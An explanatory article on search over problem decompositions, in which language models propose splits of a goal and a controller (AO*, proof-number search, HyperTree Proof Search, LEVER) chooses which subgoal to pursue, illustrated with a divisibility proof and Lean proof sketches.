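# Search over problem decompositions with learned models proposing the splits

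## What is a search over problem decompositions?

A search over problem decompositions is a method of automated problem solving that pairs a learned model with an ordinary program. The model, usually a large language model, suggests ways to break a problem into smaller ones. The program records the suggestions, chooses which smaller problem to work on next, goes back to an alternative when one breakdown fails, and combines the solutions into an answer. Researchers have taken the design furthest in formal theorem proving, where software can check every step of a proof. They have also tried it on puzzles, chemistry, planning and open-ended questions. It is still disputed whether the surrounding program helps when the model is strong, and whether a visible breakdown makes the work easier for people to oversee.

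### One goal, several ways in

Take as the goal a proof that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. (For n = 2, 3 and 4 the expression equals 6, 24 and 60.)

A *decomposition*, or *split*, is a proposal to solve a goal by solving a stated set of *subgoals*. For example, one way to split the goal of proving that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n is to prove that 2 divides it and that 3 divides it. The first subgoal holds because n³ and n are either both even or both odd. The second can be proved by checking the three possible remainders when n is divided by 3. Together, the two proofs settle the goal because 2 and 3 have no common factor. Without that condition, the inference can fail. For instance, 2 and 6 both divide 6, but their product, 12, does not.

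Induction gives another split. The first subgoal is the case n = 0, where the expression is 0. The second is to show that if 6 divides n³ − n, it also divides (n + 1)³ − (n + 1). The second expression exceeds the first by 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because either n or n + 1 is even. These two subgoals look like a complete split, but they prove the claim only for 0, 1, 2 and so on. The goal covers every integer, so the split also needs a subgoal for negative numbers, which is easy to prove because replacing n by −n only flips the sign of the expression.

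A *transformation* replaces the goal with a single different goal, chosen so that solving the new one solves the original. For example, to prove that 6 divides n³ − n, it is enough to prove that 6 divides any product of three consecutive integers, since n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1). The new goal holds because one of the three integers must be a multiple of 3 and at least one must be even.

Laid out as a tree, the options look like this:

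- Goal: 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n
  - Split by factors
    - Subgoal: 2 divides n³ − n
    - Subgoal: 3 divides n³ − n
  - Split by induction
    - Subgoal: the case n = 0
    - Subgoal: the step from n to n + 1
    - Subgoal: the negative integers
  - Transformation
    - New goal: 6 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1)

This is an *AND/OR tree*. Each goal is an *OR node*, which is solved when any one of the alternatives beneath it is solved. Each split is an *AND node*, which is solved only when all its subgoals are. A transformation behaves like a split with one subgoal. The tips of the tree are goals that can be proved directly, without further subgoals. The structure becomes an *AND/OR graph* when two routes share a subgoal. For example, a search can reach "2 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1)" by splitting first and then factoring the expression in "2 divides n³ − n", or by factoring first and then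 splitting, so one proof of that subgoal works for both routes.

The alternatives matter because a logically valid step can lead to a goal that can't be proved. For example, n³ − n equals n(n² − 1), so it would be enough to show that 6 divides n² − 1 for every n. But that goal is false, because n² − 1 is 3 when n = 2, so the search has to return to the root and take another branch. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) report in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that such dead ends are frequent when a model proposes proof steps. Their program therefore labels each goal "solved", "invalid" or "unsolved". "Solved" follows the rules above. A goal is "invalid" if the checking software has rejected every step the model suggested, or if all the accepted steps lead to invalid goals. Every other goal is "unsolved". An invalid goal may still be true, because the label only means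 that none of the model's suggested steps worked.

### Who does what

The work divides into three roles. The *proposer* is the learned model that suggests splits, transformations or direct solutions. The *controller* decides which goal comes next, when to backtrack and when to stop. The third role is to accept or reject what the proposer produces. A *checker*, such as a proof checker or a simulator, does this by fixed rules. When fixed rules can't do it, a system may use a *learned judge*, a model that estimates whether a step is right or promising and can be mistaken.

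In the prover that Lample and colleagues built, the proposer is a neural network that takes a goal and writes a *tactic*, a command for transforming it. They used the prover with Lean, among other environments. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Given the goal n + k ≤ m + k, the network writes only the tactic, such as "induction k", and Lean works out the two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. A second network, the critic, predicts how likely the search is to find a proof of a given goal. This prediction is a *value estimate*. The controller is a fixed algorithm that uses these estimates. Each time the proposer adds a new split or direct solution to a goal, the search has made one *expansion*.

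*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently in a system for web tasks. The system might split the task of finding a coffee filter for under $50 into searching for the product and applying a price filter. An ordinary program builds and traverses the AND/OR tree, calling a language model only for local jobs, which include writing the subgoals, ranking the alternatives at an OR node and deciding whether an AND node has met its objective. The same model is therefore both the proposer and the learned judge, and part of the controller's work is learned too. The system has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, although the browser does report whether an action succeeded.

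### Why not ask for the whole answer at once?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it. This procedure never erases a token. A model can write that it has made a mistake and start again, and models trained for long reasoning often do. But the bad step stays in the text and influences every later step, and no outside mechanism forces the model to return to it.

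*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows the consequence in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. When GPT-4 worked through the puzzles step by step, about 60% of its attempts could no longer reach 24 after the first step. For instance, if the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, starting with "4 + 9" leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

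GPT-4 in that experiment had no training in long self-correcting reasoning, but models with that training can still be misled by an early error. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to competition problems, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, and gave the rest back to the model as its own first step. In one version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the intact version and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Because the planted error is unusual, a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, the test mainly measures how strongly existing text influences what the model writes next.

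Errors that arise naturally also tend to come early. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* that, in failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, over 85% of the departures from valid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the text. When they sampled several new continuations from the last valid step, at least one reached the correct answer in more than 20% of the failures.

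That last result is probably the most direct argument for a program that remembers branch points, but it is a modest one, since most of the failures remained after the retries. All these reasoning models are also small and far behind the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those systems. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, says that explicit search adds flexibility and makes the process easier to observe, but does not by itself guarantee recovery from error. Being able to go back helps little if nothing detects that the current branch is bad.

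### Chains, partial solutions and subproblems

People use the words "steps", "branches" and "decomposition" for structures that work quite differently.

A chain of reasoning steps is one sequence in which each step builds on those before it. In the running example, the steps might be to factor the expression, observe that one factor is a multiple of 3, observe that another is even, and conclude. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) treats such a chain as a search that greedily follows a single path and never backtracks.

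In a tree of partial solutions, each node holds an unfinished attempt at the whole problem, and its children are competing ways to continue. Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al.) searches such a tree, using a language model to judge the branches. In the Game of 24, for example, the step 13 − 9 = 4 leads to a node with 4, 4 and 10 remaining, 10 − 4 = 6 leads to one with 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the puzzle. A single path from the root to a leaf is a complete solution, so the search can discard the rest of the tree. Tree of Thoughts uses the term "thought decomposition" for choosing how much text counts as one step, such as a few words, an equation or a paragraph, which does not divide the problem into subproblems.

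A tree of subproblems divides the problem itself into parts. For example, proving that 6 divides n³ − n can be split into proving that 2 divides it and proving that 3 divides it. Both proofs are needed to answer the original question. If the proof for 3 is never found, the split fails, but the proof for 2 can still be used in any other split that needs it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, make the same distinction between trees in which one path suffices and trees whose leaves must all be combined. They place most tree methods for language models in the first group. They say the order of visiting nodes hardly matters in the second group, because the search has to visit every node anyway. This is true only if each goal has exactly one split. When a goal has alternative splits, the AND/OR tree needs only one of them to succeed at each OR node but every subgoal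 to be solved at each AND node, so a poor order can exhaust the budget on a branch that can't be solved. The search procedure also has to change. A search over partial solutions can follow one path at a time, whereas the prover of Lample and colleagues picks one tactic at each goal and then follows *all* the resulting subgoals, so a single pass selects an entire candidate proof with unproved goals at its leaves.

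### From hand-written rules to learned ones

Most of this predates language models by decades. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver in 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes it. Its central technique was *means–ends analysis*, in which the program computed a difference between the present situation and the desired one, then looked for an operator known to reduce that kind of difference. If the operator's conditions did not yet hold, meeting them became a subproblem, and the program ran a new copy of itself to solve it. Nilsson (2010) gives the example of getting a boy called Sammy from home to school. Driving would reduce the difference in place, but it requires a working battery and the battery is dead. The program therefore takes on the subproblem of getting a new battery, solves it by calling a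 mechanic, and then returns to the drive.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which he presented in 1959 at the same Paris conference as the General Problem Solver, also worked backward through subgoals. To prove two angles equal, it might try to prove that they were corresponding angles of congruent triangles. It first tested each subgoal against a diagram stored as a list of coordinates and dropped any that failed, since a statement false in the diagram could not be a theorem. Testing the claim that 6 divides n² − 1 with n = 2 saves effort in the same way, because 6 does not divide 3.

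By 1970 the distinction between the two kinds of tree was standard. Nilsson (1970), in *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted methods into the "state-space approach", "problem reduction", and formal logic. A state-space search moves from one situation to the next, as in the Game of 24. Problem reduction replaces problems with subproblems, which are naturally drawn as an AND/OR tree.

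Planning research turned problem reduction into a practical tool. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, represented a plan as a partial ordering of actions, which avoids fixing the order of subgoals too early. His planner, NOAH, belonged to a project to guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. Tate (1976) describes how the system broke tasks into increasingly detailed steps, and at each level the apprentice could indicate whether he was able to perform them. Such systems became known as *hierarchical task network* planners. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) gives the current definition, in which a planner takes a sequence of tasks and keeps decomposing them until only directly executable actions remain. Schemas called *methods*, which have preconditions, specify how to decompose each task, and one task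 may have several methods. In AND/OR terms, the task is the goal and each method is a split. The parts of a plan can interfere with each other, unlike the parts of the two divisibility proofs, so planners such as NOAH also check each newly expanded network for conflicts (*An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, 2014).

In the classical form of all these systems, people wrote the rules for splitting problems. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes how long it takes to encode a task network and lists earlier efforts to learn one from data. Lobo and colleagues observe that ready-made schemas rarely exist for complex web tasks. The systems of the last few years add a language model, which can suggest a split for a goal that no programmer anticipated. The model replaces more of the hand-written rules in some systems than in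 others. In Lean, people still wrote the tactics and the logic behind them, and the model chooses a tactic and fills in its details. For web tasks, the model writes the subgoals from scratch.

The drawback of this freedom is that a proposer can keep producing suggestions without limit, some of them unsound and many of them useless, whereas a planner with five methods for a task can try all five and know that it has finished. Lample and colleagues point out that if every tactic sampled at a goal fails, the search gains no information about where to sample next.

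## How does the search decide which subproblem to work on next?

A proposer can always suggest another split, so a controller with a limited budget needs a way to compare the goals it could work on. Most controllers compare them by cost, which can be money, computing time, the length of the finished proof or anything else that adds up over the parts of a solution.

### The cost of a goal

Two rules give the cost of everything in an AND/OR tree:

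- A split costs its own cost plus the sum of the costs of its subgoals.
- A goal costs as much as its cheapest split.

Goals that need no further work have a cost of 0, and goals known to be impossible have infinite cost. The controller uses a value estimate for every other goal at the tips of the tree. In *Additive AND/OR Graphs*, Martelli and Montanari (1973) obtained graphs of this kind by recasting dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems, as problem reduction. They gave two ways to search such graphs and proved that both find a lowest-cost solution whenever one exists.

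Suppose a goal has two splits. Split A costs 0.10 and has subgoals estimated at 0.30 and 0.50. Split B also costs 0.10 and has one subgoal, estimated at 0.60.

| | Own cost | Subgoals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Split B, at first | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Split B, after a closer look | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The controller starts with B, because 0.70 is less than 0.90. It expands B's subgoal and finds that every way of solving it has a cost of at least 0.95. That raises B's total to 1.05, so the controller switches to A, whose total is still 0.90. If expanding A's subgoals pushes its total above 1.05, the controller will go back to B.

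### Depth-first search

The simplest controller, depth-first search, ignores how much work each subgoal takes. It accepts the first split it gets and works on the first subgoal, splitting that further if necessary, until the branch succeeds or fails. After a failure, it returns to the most recent goal with an untried alternative. It needs to store only the current path and the alternatives along it. In the example, it would start on A because A came first, and it would stay there until it solved A or failed, however much work that took.

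A language model can always suggest another split, so the designer has to decide what counts as failure. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean prover that explores its graph depth-first. The prover first prompts a general-purpose language model for a direct proof of the goal, and requests a split only if that fails. Another language model call reviews the split, and the search backtracks if the subgoals look irrelevant or no easier than the original goal. LEAP also keeps the whole graph, so a lemma proved on an abandoned branch remains available. With this simple ordering, LEAP solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam Competition, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates.

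The search can also decide when to stop retrying by weighing another attempt's chance of success against its cost. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that estimates both from the failed Lean attempts on the current target, then either tries again or restarts from a new split. On part of PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems in formal languages, the controller cut costs by an average of 28.9% against a fixed-step baseline while preserving performance. Much of the waste in these systems evidently comes from persisting with attempts that will fail.

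### AO*

AO* applies the cost rules directly. It stores every goal and split generated so far, with the current cost of each, and marks the cheapest split at every goal. Gao (2021), in *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search*, sets out the algorithm as a loop:

1. Follow the marks down from the root, taking the marked split at each goal and all the subgoals of each split. This traces the cheapest partial solution.
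2. Expand any one of the unsolved goals at its tips.
3. Give each new goal a value estimate.
4. Recalculate costs from the expanded goal upward, and move a mark wherever a different split has become the cheapest.

The loop ends when the root is solved. Unlike depth-first search, AO* can switch branches before one fails, because a rise in one estimate can move a mark near the root and redirect the whole search. According to *A Framework for Searching AND/OR Graphs with Cycles*, Martelli and Montanari published the algorithm as HS in 1978, and Nilsson modified it and renamed it AO* in 1980.

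AO* finds a cheapest solution if its estimates are *admissible*, meaning that none of them exceeds the true cost. When the marked solution is complete, every rejected alternative has an estimated total at least as high, and its true total can't be lower than that estimate. Overestimates break the guarantee. If A's true cost were 0.55 instead of the estimated 0.90, the search could finish B for 0.70 and stop without discovering the cheaper route. Good estimates also let the search leave much of the graph unexpanded. *Literati* (2026) explains that bottom-up dynamic programming has to evaluate every subproblem, while a search with admissible estimates can prove a solution optimal after expanding only the relevant part of the graph.

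The arbitrary choice in step 2 can waste work. Gao gives an example in which expanding one subgoal of a split reveals that the split's cost is too high. The algorithm switches to the better branch at once if it expands that subgoal first, but if it starts with the other subgoal, it expands both before switching.

Cycles are a more serious problem. A proposer may reduce goal P to goal Q and later reduce Q back to P, which is circular reasoning in a proof. *A Framework for Searching AND/OR Graphs with Cycles* shows that AO* may never terminate in this case, even when a solution exists. Provers therefore keep cycles out of the structure. LEAP adds a split only after checking that it doesn't create a cycle. The prover of Lample and colleagues deletes any tactic that creates one and restarts the current pass from the root, which is simple but can discard some valid proofs.

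### Proof-number search

Victor Allis developed proof-number search in the 1990s for solving games. In a game tree, the OR nodes are positions where the player needs one good move, and the AND nodes are positions where every reply by the opponent needs an answer. The method needs no value estimates, because it counts unexpanded goals instead. A node's *proof number* is the smallest number of these that the search would have to solve in order to solve the node. Its *disproof number* is the smallest number that would have to fail in order to rule the node out. A new goal starts with 1 for both, and the numbers combine as follows:

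| | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (OR node) | smallest among its splits | sum over its splits |
| Split (AND node) | sum over its subgoals | smallest among its subgoals |

The search goes down from the root, taking the split with the lowest proof number at each goal and the subgoal with the lowest disproof number at each split. In the earlier example, A has two subgoals and a proof number of 2, while B has one subgoal and a proof number of 1, so the search begins with B. If B's subgoal turns out to have only one split, with three subgoals, B's proof number rises to 3 and the search moves to A. It expands one of A's two subgoals and finds two alternative splits, each with a single subgoal. Ruling out the expanded subgoal would now require both splits to fail, so its disproof number is 2. The search turns next to A's other subgoal, whose disproof number is still 1, because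 it is the quicker way to find out that A won't work.

The disproof number fills the gap AO* leaves in step 2. Gao proposes a general version that uses two estimates for each goal, one of the effort needed to solve it and one of the effort needed to rule it out. He conjectures that it would dominate AO* when both estimates are sound.

*Proof-Number Search and its Variants* notes that the method's counting leads the search to slim subtrees before wide ones, but a slim subtree isn't always an easy one. For the claim that 6 divides n³ − n, the dead-end transformation to "6 divides n² − 1" creates one new goal and the sound split by factors creates two, so proof-number search would try the dead end first. The search can abandon a false goal quickly if it can recognise that the goal is false. This is possible in a game, because the rules give a complete list of moves and a position is lost once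 every move fails. When a language model proposes the splits, a disproof number of 0 means only that its suggestions so far have failed.

Basic proof-number search is also limited by memory, because it stores the whole expanded tree and has to stop when memory runs out. A depth-first variant stores only the current path and the immediate alternatives along it. Each goal on the path has one threshold for its proof number and another for its disproof number. When either number reaches its threshold, the search leaves that branch for a more promising one. The variant discards numbers it has calculated and may have to calculate them again. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025) combines the two versions on 1,024 processor cores. Its program ran up to 333 times as fast as the sequential depth-first variant and settled 42 new positions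 in the pencil-and-paper game Sprouts.

Shared subgoals also distort the counts. *Proof-Set Search* (Müller, 2001) points out that the search can count a node twice when two routes lead to it, and that exact corrections are too slow to be practical. A lemma that several subgoals need can therefore make a split look harder than it is.

### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues' HyperTree Proof Search works with probabilities of success. Like the game-playing program AlphaZero, it adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which makes many passes through a tree and averages the results. For each tactic it has tried at each goal, HyperTree Proof Search stores the number of visits, N, and the total value those visits returned, W. The average, Q = W/N, is its current estimate of how good the tactic is.

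Each pass of the search selects a whole candidate proof, including all the subgoals of every chosen tactic, expands its open goals, and then sends their values back up the proof. A solved goal has value 1, an invalid goal has value 0, and the critic network estimates the rest. The value of a split is the product of its subgoals' values, so if two subgoals have a 0.8 and a 0.5 chance of being proved, the split has a 0.4 chance.

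The product is closely related to the cost rule for splits, because multiplying chances is equivalent to adding costs when each cost is the negative logarithm of a chance. The two methods differ in their rule for goals. AO* uses only the best split, at its latest cost, while HyperTree Proof Search averages over all its visits to a tactic. One poor result therefore lowers a tactic's average without ruling the tactic out. However, if a tactic leads to an invalid goal, the program removes it immediately.

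To pick a tactic, the program balances its record so far against the proposer's opinion. One of the two formulas that Lample and colleagues tested, called PUCT, scores each tactic t at a goal as

score(t) = Q(t) + c · P(t) · √(total visits to the goal's tactics) / (1 + N(t))

where P(t) is the probability that the proposer assigns to the tactic and c is a constant. As an illustration with c = 1, suppose that a favoured tactic has P = 0.6, nine visits and an average value of 0.2. Its score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.38. A rival with P = 0.1 and no visits starts with a default value of 0.5 and scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.8, so the program tries the rival. If that visit returns only 0.05, the rival's score drops to about 0.21, the favourite's edges up to 0.39, and the program goes back to the favourite.

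Lample and colleagues' program follows all the subgoals at once, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo tree search follows a single path. An earlier prover, Holophrasm, also followed single paths, treating a proof as a game against an opponent who picks the hardest subgoal. Lample and colleagues argue that such a search can overlook a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. Following every subgoal is practical because most tactics produce only one or two.

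Multiplying the values assumes that the subgoals' chances of being solved are independent, which is a simplification. In Lean, some subgoals can't be treated separately. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 through an unspecified number m, which leaves the subgoals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Choosing m = 7 solves the first but makes the second impossible. LeanTree detects such links and keeps the linked goals in one node.

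The critic's value estimates help the search prove more theorems. When Lample and colleagues replaced them with a constant 0.5, the share of test theorems proved within eight attempts in Metamath, a simple formal language based on substitution, fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. On a set of identities that the system also practised on during training, the share fell from 78.1% to 65.6%.

The choice of search algorithm may not matter much. In *The Mathematical Game*, Pierre, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2023) tested several search methods in the Holophrasm prover on the same 200 Metamath theorems. Most results levelled off at around 140 theorems proved, and the best combination reached 144. Their adaptation of HyperTree Proof Search was probably the weakest method, although it improved most when given more time. The number of splits considered at each goal mattered more. In a simple fixed-depth search,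 raising it from two to nine increased the theorems proved from 78 to 117, while searching one level deeper added between one and five. The networks often ranked the right step well below the top, and a good search order can't help if the proposer never supplies a workable split. The test was small, the prover was old, and the HyperTree adaptation differed from the original algorithm, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods rank today.

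### LEVER: splitting the same goal again

AO*, proof-number search and HyperTree Proof Search all expand a goal once and then choose among the results. But a language model can propose a different split each time it is asked, and a second split may take much less work to complete than the first. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao et al., 2026) therefore adapts AO* by adding "ask for a new split" to the options at every goal.

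In LEVER, a language model expands each goal by interacting with Lean. The model writes a proof of the goal that may rely on new lemmas. It proves the small lemmas immediately and leaves the large ones open as subgoals. The Lean kernel checks that the proof would hold if the open lemmas did. Every goal also has an extra child, which Jain and colleagues call the *prior*, that represents a split not yet written. The prior holds an estimate of the effort needed to finish the goal by starting afresh.

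LEVER selects goals as AO* does. It descends from the root, following the option with the lowest estimated cost at each goal and visiting every subgoal of each split it follows. If the lowest-cost option at a goal is its prior, LEVER expands that goal, even if it already has splits. Because the estimates are noisy, LEVER replaces an existing split only if that split's estimated cost is at least 1.85 times that of a new one. Jain and colleagues set this threshold to the typical spread in cost they found when they had the model split each of 162 goals six times. LEVER can expand up to 25 goals at the same time.

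After an expansion, a language model reads each new subgoal and predicts which of seven price ranges it falls in, from under $0.016 to over $0.512. The prompt includes 40 examples from earlier runs. These calls make up less than 1% of total spending. On held-out goals, the model chose the right range 34% of the time and came within one range 75% of the time, and its predictions were too low by an average factor of about 1.5.

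Backpropagation then carries the new costs upward and corrects the estimates along the way. If V₀ is the original estimate for a goal and v₁ to vₖ are the costs of the k splits drawn so far, the new estimate V satisfies

log V = (n · log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k)

The weight n is the number of actual splits that the original estimate counts as. It comes from the calibration runs and is small when prediction errors have been large compared with the natural spread between splits. For example, suppose the estimate was $0.10, one split came out at $0.40, and n = 1, so the two count equally. The new estimate is their geometric mean, √(0.10 × 0.40) = $0.20. If a second split also came out at $0.40, the estimate would rise to about $0.25. Averaging logarithms in this way suits costs that vary by multiples, because it treats a result four times too high and one four times too low as errors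 of the same size. A failed attempt gives no cost to average, so LEVER multiplies the estimate by 1.85 instead.

When the aim is to save money, LEVER compares only the remaining costs. Suppose that in the earlier example the search has spent 0.60 on B's subgoal and expects to need another 0.35. B's total is still 1.05, which is more than A's 0.90. But finishing B now costs only 0.35, while A's two subgoals would cost 0.80, so it makes sense to stay with B. If the aim is a short proof, the calculation also includes the lines already written, because they count towards the proof's length.

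Jain and colleagues proved in Lean that the costs at every goal are exact if the estimates are exact. The proof counts a shared subgoal once for each use. Counting it only once would be more accurate, but it makes finding the lowest-cost solution NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. LEVER avoids this problem by assigning the cost of each shared subgoal to one goal, normally the one whose split introduced it, and adding nothing for the other goals that use it. The proof also doesn't cover mistaken reports that a goal is false. The model can make such a report with only an informal reason, and LEVER then gives the goal infinite cost without a formal disproof. A mistaken report could stop LEVER from exploring a useful branch, but it could not cause LEVER to accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks the final proof.

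### What LEVER saved, and why

Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an open-source agent from NearAI, which led the PutnamBench rankings at the time. The NearAI agent is a single-agent baseline that keeps its whole attempt and all of Lean's error messages in one long conversation. Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 80 problems, with a budget of $3 per problem. Unsolved problems counted as costing the full $3.

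| | LEVER | NearAI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 96.3% | 80.0% |
| Mean cost per problem | $0.95 | $1.44 |
| Input tokens per problem | 17.9 million | 42.0 million |
| Output tokens per problem | 0.62 million | 0.36 million |

LEVER produced more output than the baseline but used less than half as much input. Jain and colleagues attribute the reduction in input to LEVER's smaller contexts. Each turn of a conversation sends the whole history back to the model, so if every turn adds the same amount of text, the total input grows with the square of the number of turns. Dividing one long conversation into ten equal ones would then cut the input to about a tenth. The actual reduction is smaller because each of LEVER's conversations begins with a general plan for the proof and some text inherited from the parent goal.

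The size of the saving depends on how the input is priced. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed and stored, in this case about a thirtieth of the normal price. The baseline, which runs as a single conversation, benefits more from this discount. To keep unequal discounts from affecting the comparison, Jain and colleagues assumed that both systems had 90% of their input stored, a rate between the two they had observed. With the discounts each system actually received, LEVER cost $0.90 per problem and the baseline $1.07, a saving of 16% instead of 34%. At those prices, the baseline solved 86.3% of the problems within budget, still ten percentage points fewer than LEVER.

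The choice of problems also limits what we can conclude from the result. NearAI's published run had already solved all 672 problems in the collection, so the experiment measures what each system can do for $3, not which problems are beyond the baseline. Jain and colleagues ranked the problems from most to least expensive in that run and took numbers 51 to 150, using 20 to calibrate LEVER's estimates and 80 for the test. This leaves out the easy problems that make up most of the collection, where splitting may bring little benefit, and the 50 hardest, where it might matter most. Ranking by the baseline's spending could also favour LEVER by selecting problems that are harder for the baseline than for other systems. But some of them were probably expensive through bad luck, which would make the baseline look better on a second run.

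Without limits, the model split too much, even on simple problems, so Jain and colleagues added two rules. LEVER must prove a goal directly, without splitting it, if the value estimates put its cost below about $0.13 or if it lies five levels below the root.

The cost rules seldom did the job they were designed for. In one problem from 1972, LEVER estimated the root at $0.72, and the first split left three subgoals estimated at a total of $1.54. Because that was more than 1.85 times the root's estimate, LEVER rejected the split and generated another before attempting any of the three. The second split left two subgoals estimated at $0.91, and LEVER proved both, for a total cost of $1.75. Jain and colleagues report that such rejections were rare and that not every new split saved money. The comparison is also between two complete systems that differ in their planning stage and tools as well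 as their search. It is good evidence for working on subgoals in separate, short conversations, but much weaker evidence that choosing among them by estimated cost is better than taking them in a fixed order.

### Searching for a better proof

The same algorithm can also optimize for other properties of the proof. LEVER can add a penalty for an undesirable feature to the remaining computing cost, such as $0.10 for every theorem the proof cites from outside the problem's subject. On 20 problems that the NearAI agent had already solved, this penalty reduced such citations by an average of 42% relative to the agent's proofs, at $1.85 per problem. Asking the agent to rewrite its finished proofs reduced these citations by 33% and cost $2.88, including the original search. Rewriting worked better for proof length, shortening the proofs by 31% for $1.83, compared with 21% for $2.59 with LEVER. This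 makes sense because an editor can often shorten a proof line by line, but avoiding a whole area of mathematics usually requires a different argument.

These experiments also exposed a problem with pairing AO* with a proposer that never runs out of splits. The natural estimate for an open goal was zero outside citations, since a proof may need none. That estimate is admissible, as AO* requires, but it gave every unwritten split a perfect score, so LEVER kept generating new ones and its graphs grew huge. Jain and colleagues fixed the problem by assuming four outside citations for every open goal. The search then settles on a proof, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best one.

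## How can a split be checked before its parts are solved?

A search can use a lot of compute on the parts of a split before finding that their solutions don't combine to solve the original problem. In formal mathematics, the search can rule this out at the start, because Lean can confirm that the subgoals together imply the goal before any of them is proved.

### Proofs with gaps

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. It issues a warning at each one but lets the rest of the file use the unproved statement as if it were established. A *proof sketch* uses the placeholder to record a split. It is a formal proof of the goal that assumes some lemmas, each marked `sorry`. Here is a sketch for splitting the claim that 6 divides n³ − n by factors, where `ℤ` stands for the integers and `∣` for "divides":

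```
lemma two_divides (n : ℤ) : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
lemma three_divides (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry

theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h2 := two_divides n
  have h3 := three_divides n
  omega
```

The two lemmas are the subgoals. The proof of the theorem has no gap. Its first two lines apply the lemmas to the given n, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, derives divisibility by 6. Lean checks this argument in full, whether or not the lemmas are true. Once the search has replaced both placeholders with proofs, the file is a complete proof of the theorem.

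In Lample and colleagues' prover, the model names a tactic and Lean computes the subgoals, so every split Lean accepts is valid. In a proof sketch, the model writes the subgoals itself. This lets it introduce lemmas that no single tactic would produce, but Lean then has to check that those lemmas are enough to prove the original goal.

The check works only if the placeholder `sorry` stays out of the main proof, since otherwise any list of lemmas would pass. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for verifying software, therefore prompts its model to leave the helper lemmas as `sorry` but to prove the main theorem from them without it. The same prompt suggests splits that follow the form of the goal. For example, the model can prove "P and Q" with a lemma for each part, or A = D with the lemmas A = B, B = C and C = D.

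A sketch can also come from a failed proof. In *MechMath* (2026), the model writes a whole proof and tries to repair the errors that Lean reports. After a fixed number of rounds, a program puts `sorry` in place of each block that still fails, and these gaps become the subgoals. The program has to copy each gap's assumptions along with its goal, or the subgoal's proof may not fit back into the original.

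Some systems postpone checking whether the parts of a split are enough to solve the whole. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover whose model first writes a *blueprint*, a graph of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem, with every proof left out, including the theorem's. Lean checks that the statements are well formed, and further tests check that the graph has no cycles and that every lemma is connected to the theorem. The prover tests whether the lemmas are enough only when it tries to derive the theorem from them. By then it may have proved several lemmas that don't help, although it keeps them when it revises the blueprint.

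### Bad splits that pass

Lean's check shows that a split is valid, but a valid split can still be useless. Here are three bad ways to split the claim that 6 divides n³ − n:

| Proposed subgoals | Problem | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 divides n³ − n, and 4 divides n³ − n | Divisibility by 2 and 4 doesn't give divisibility by 6, as the number 4 shows | Rejected |
| 12 divides n³ − n | False when n = 2, where the expression is 6 | Accepted |
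| 6 divides n − n³ | The original goal with the sign changed | Accepted |

Lean rejects the split into divisibility by 2 and by 4 because `omega` can't derive divisibility by 6 from those two facts. Lean is checking the written argument, not the choice of subgoals. The claim that 4 divides n³ − n for every n is false, and anything follows from a false statement. A proposer could set n = 2, conclude that 4 divides 6, and use the contradiction to derive the theorem. Lean would accept that sketch. No false theorem would result, because the search could never prove the false subgoal, but it could waste a lot of effort trying.

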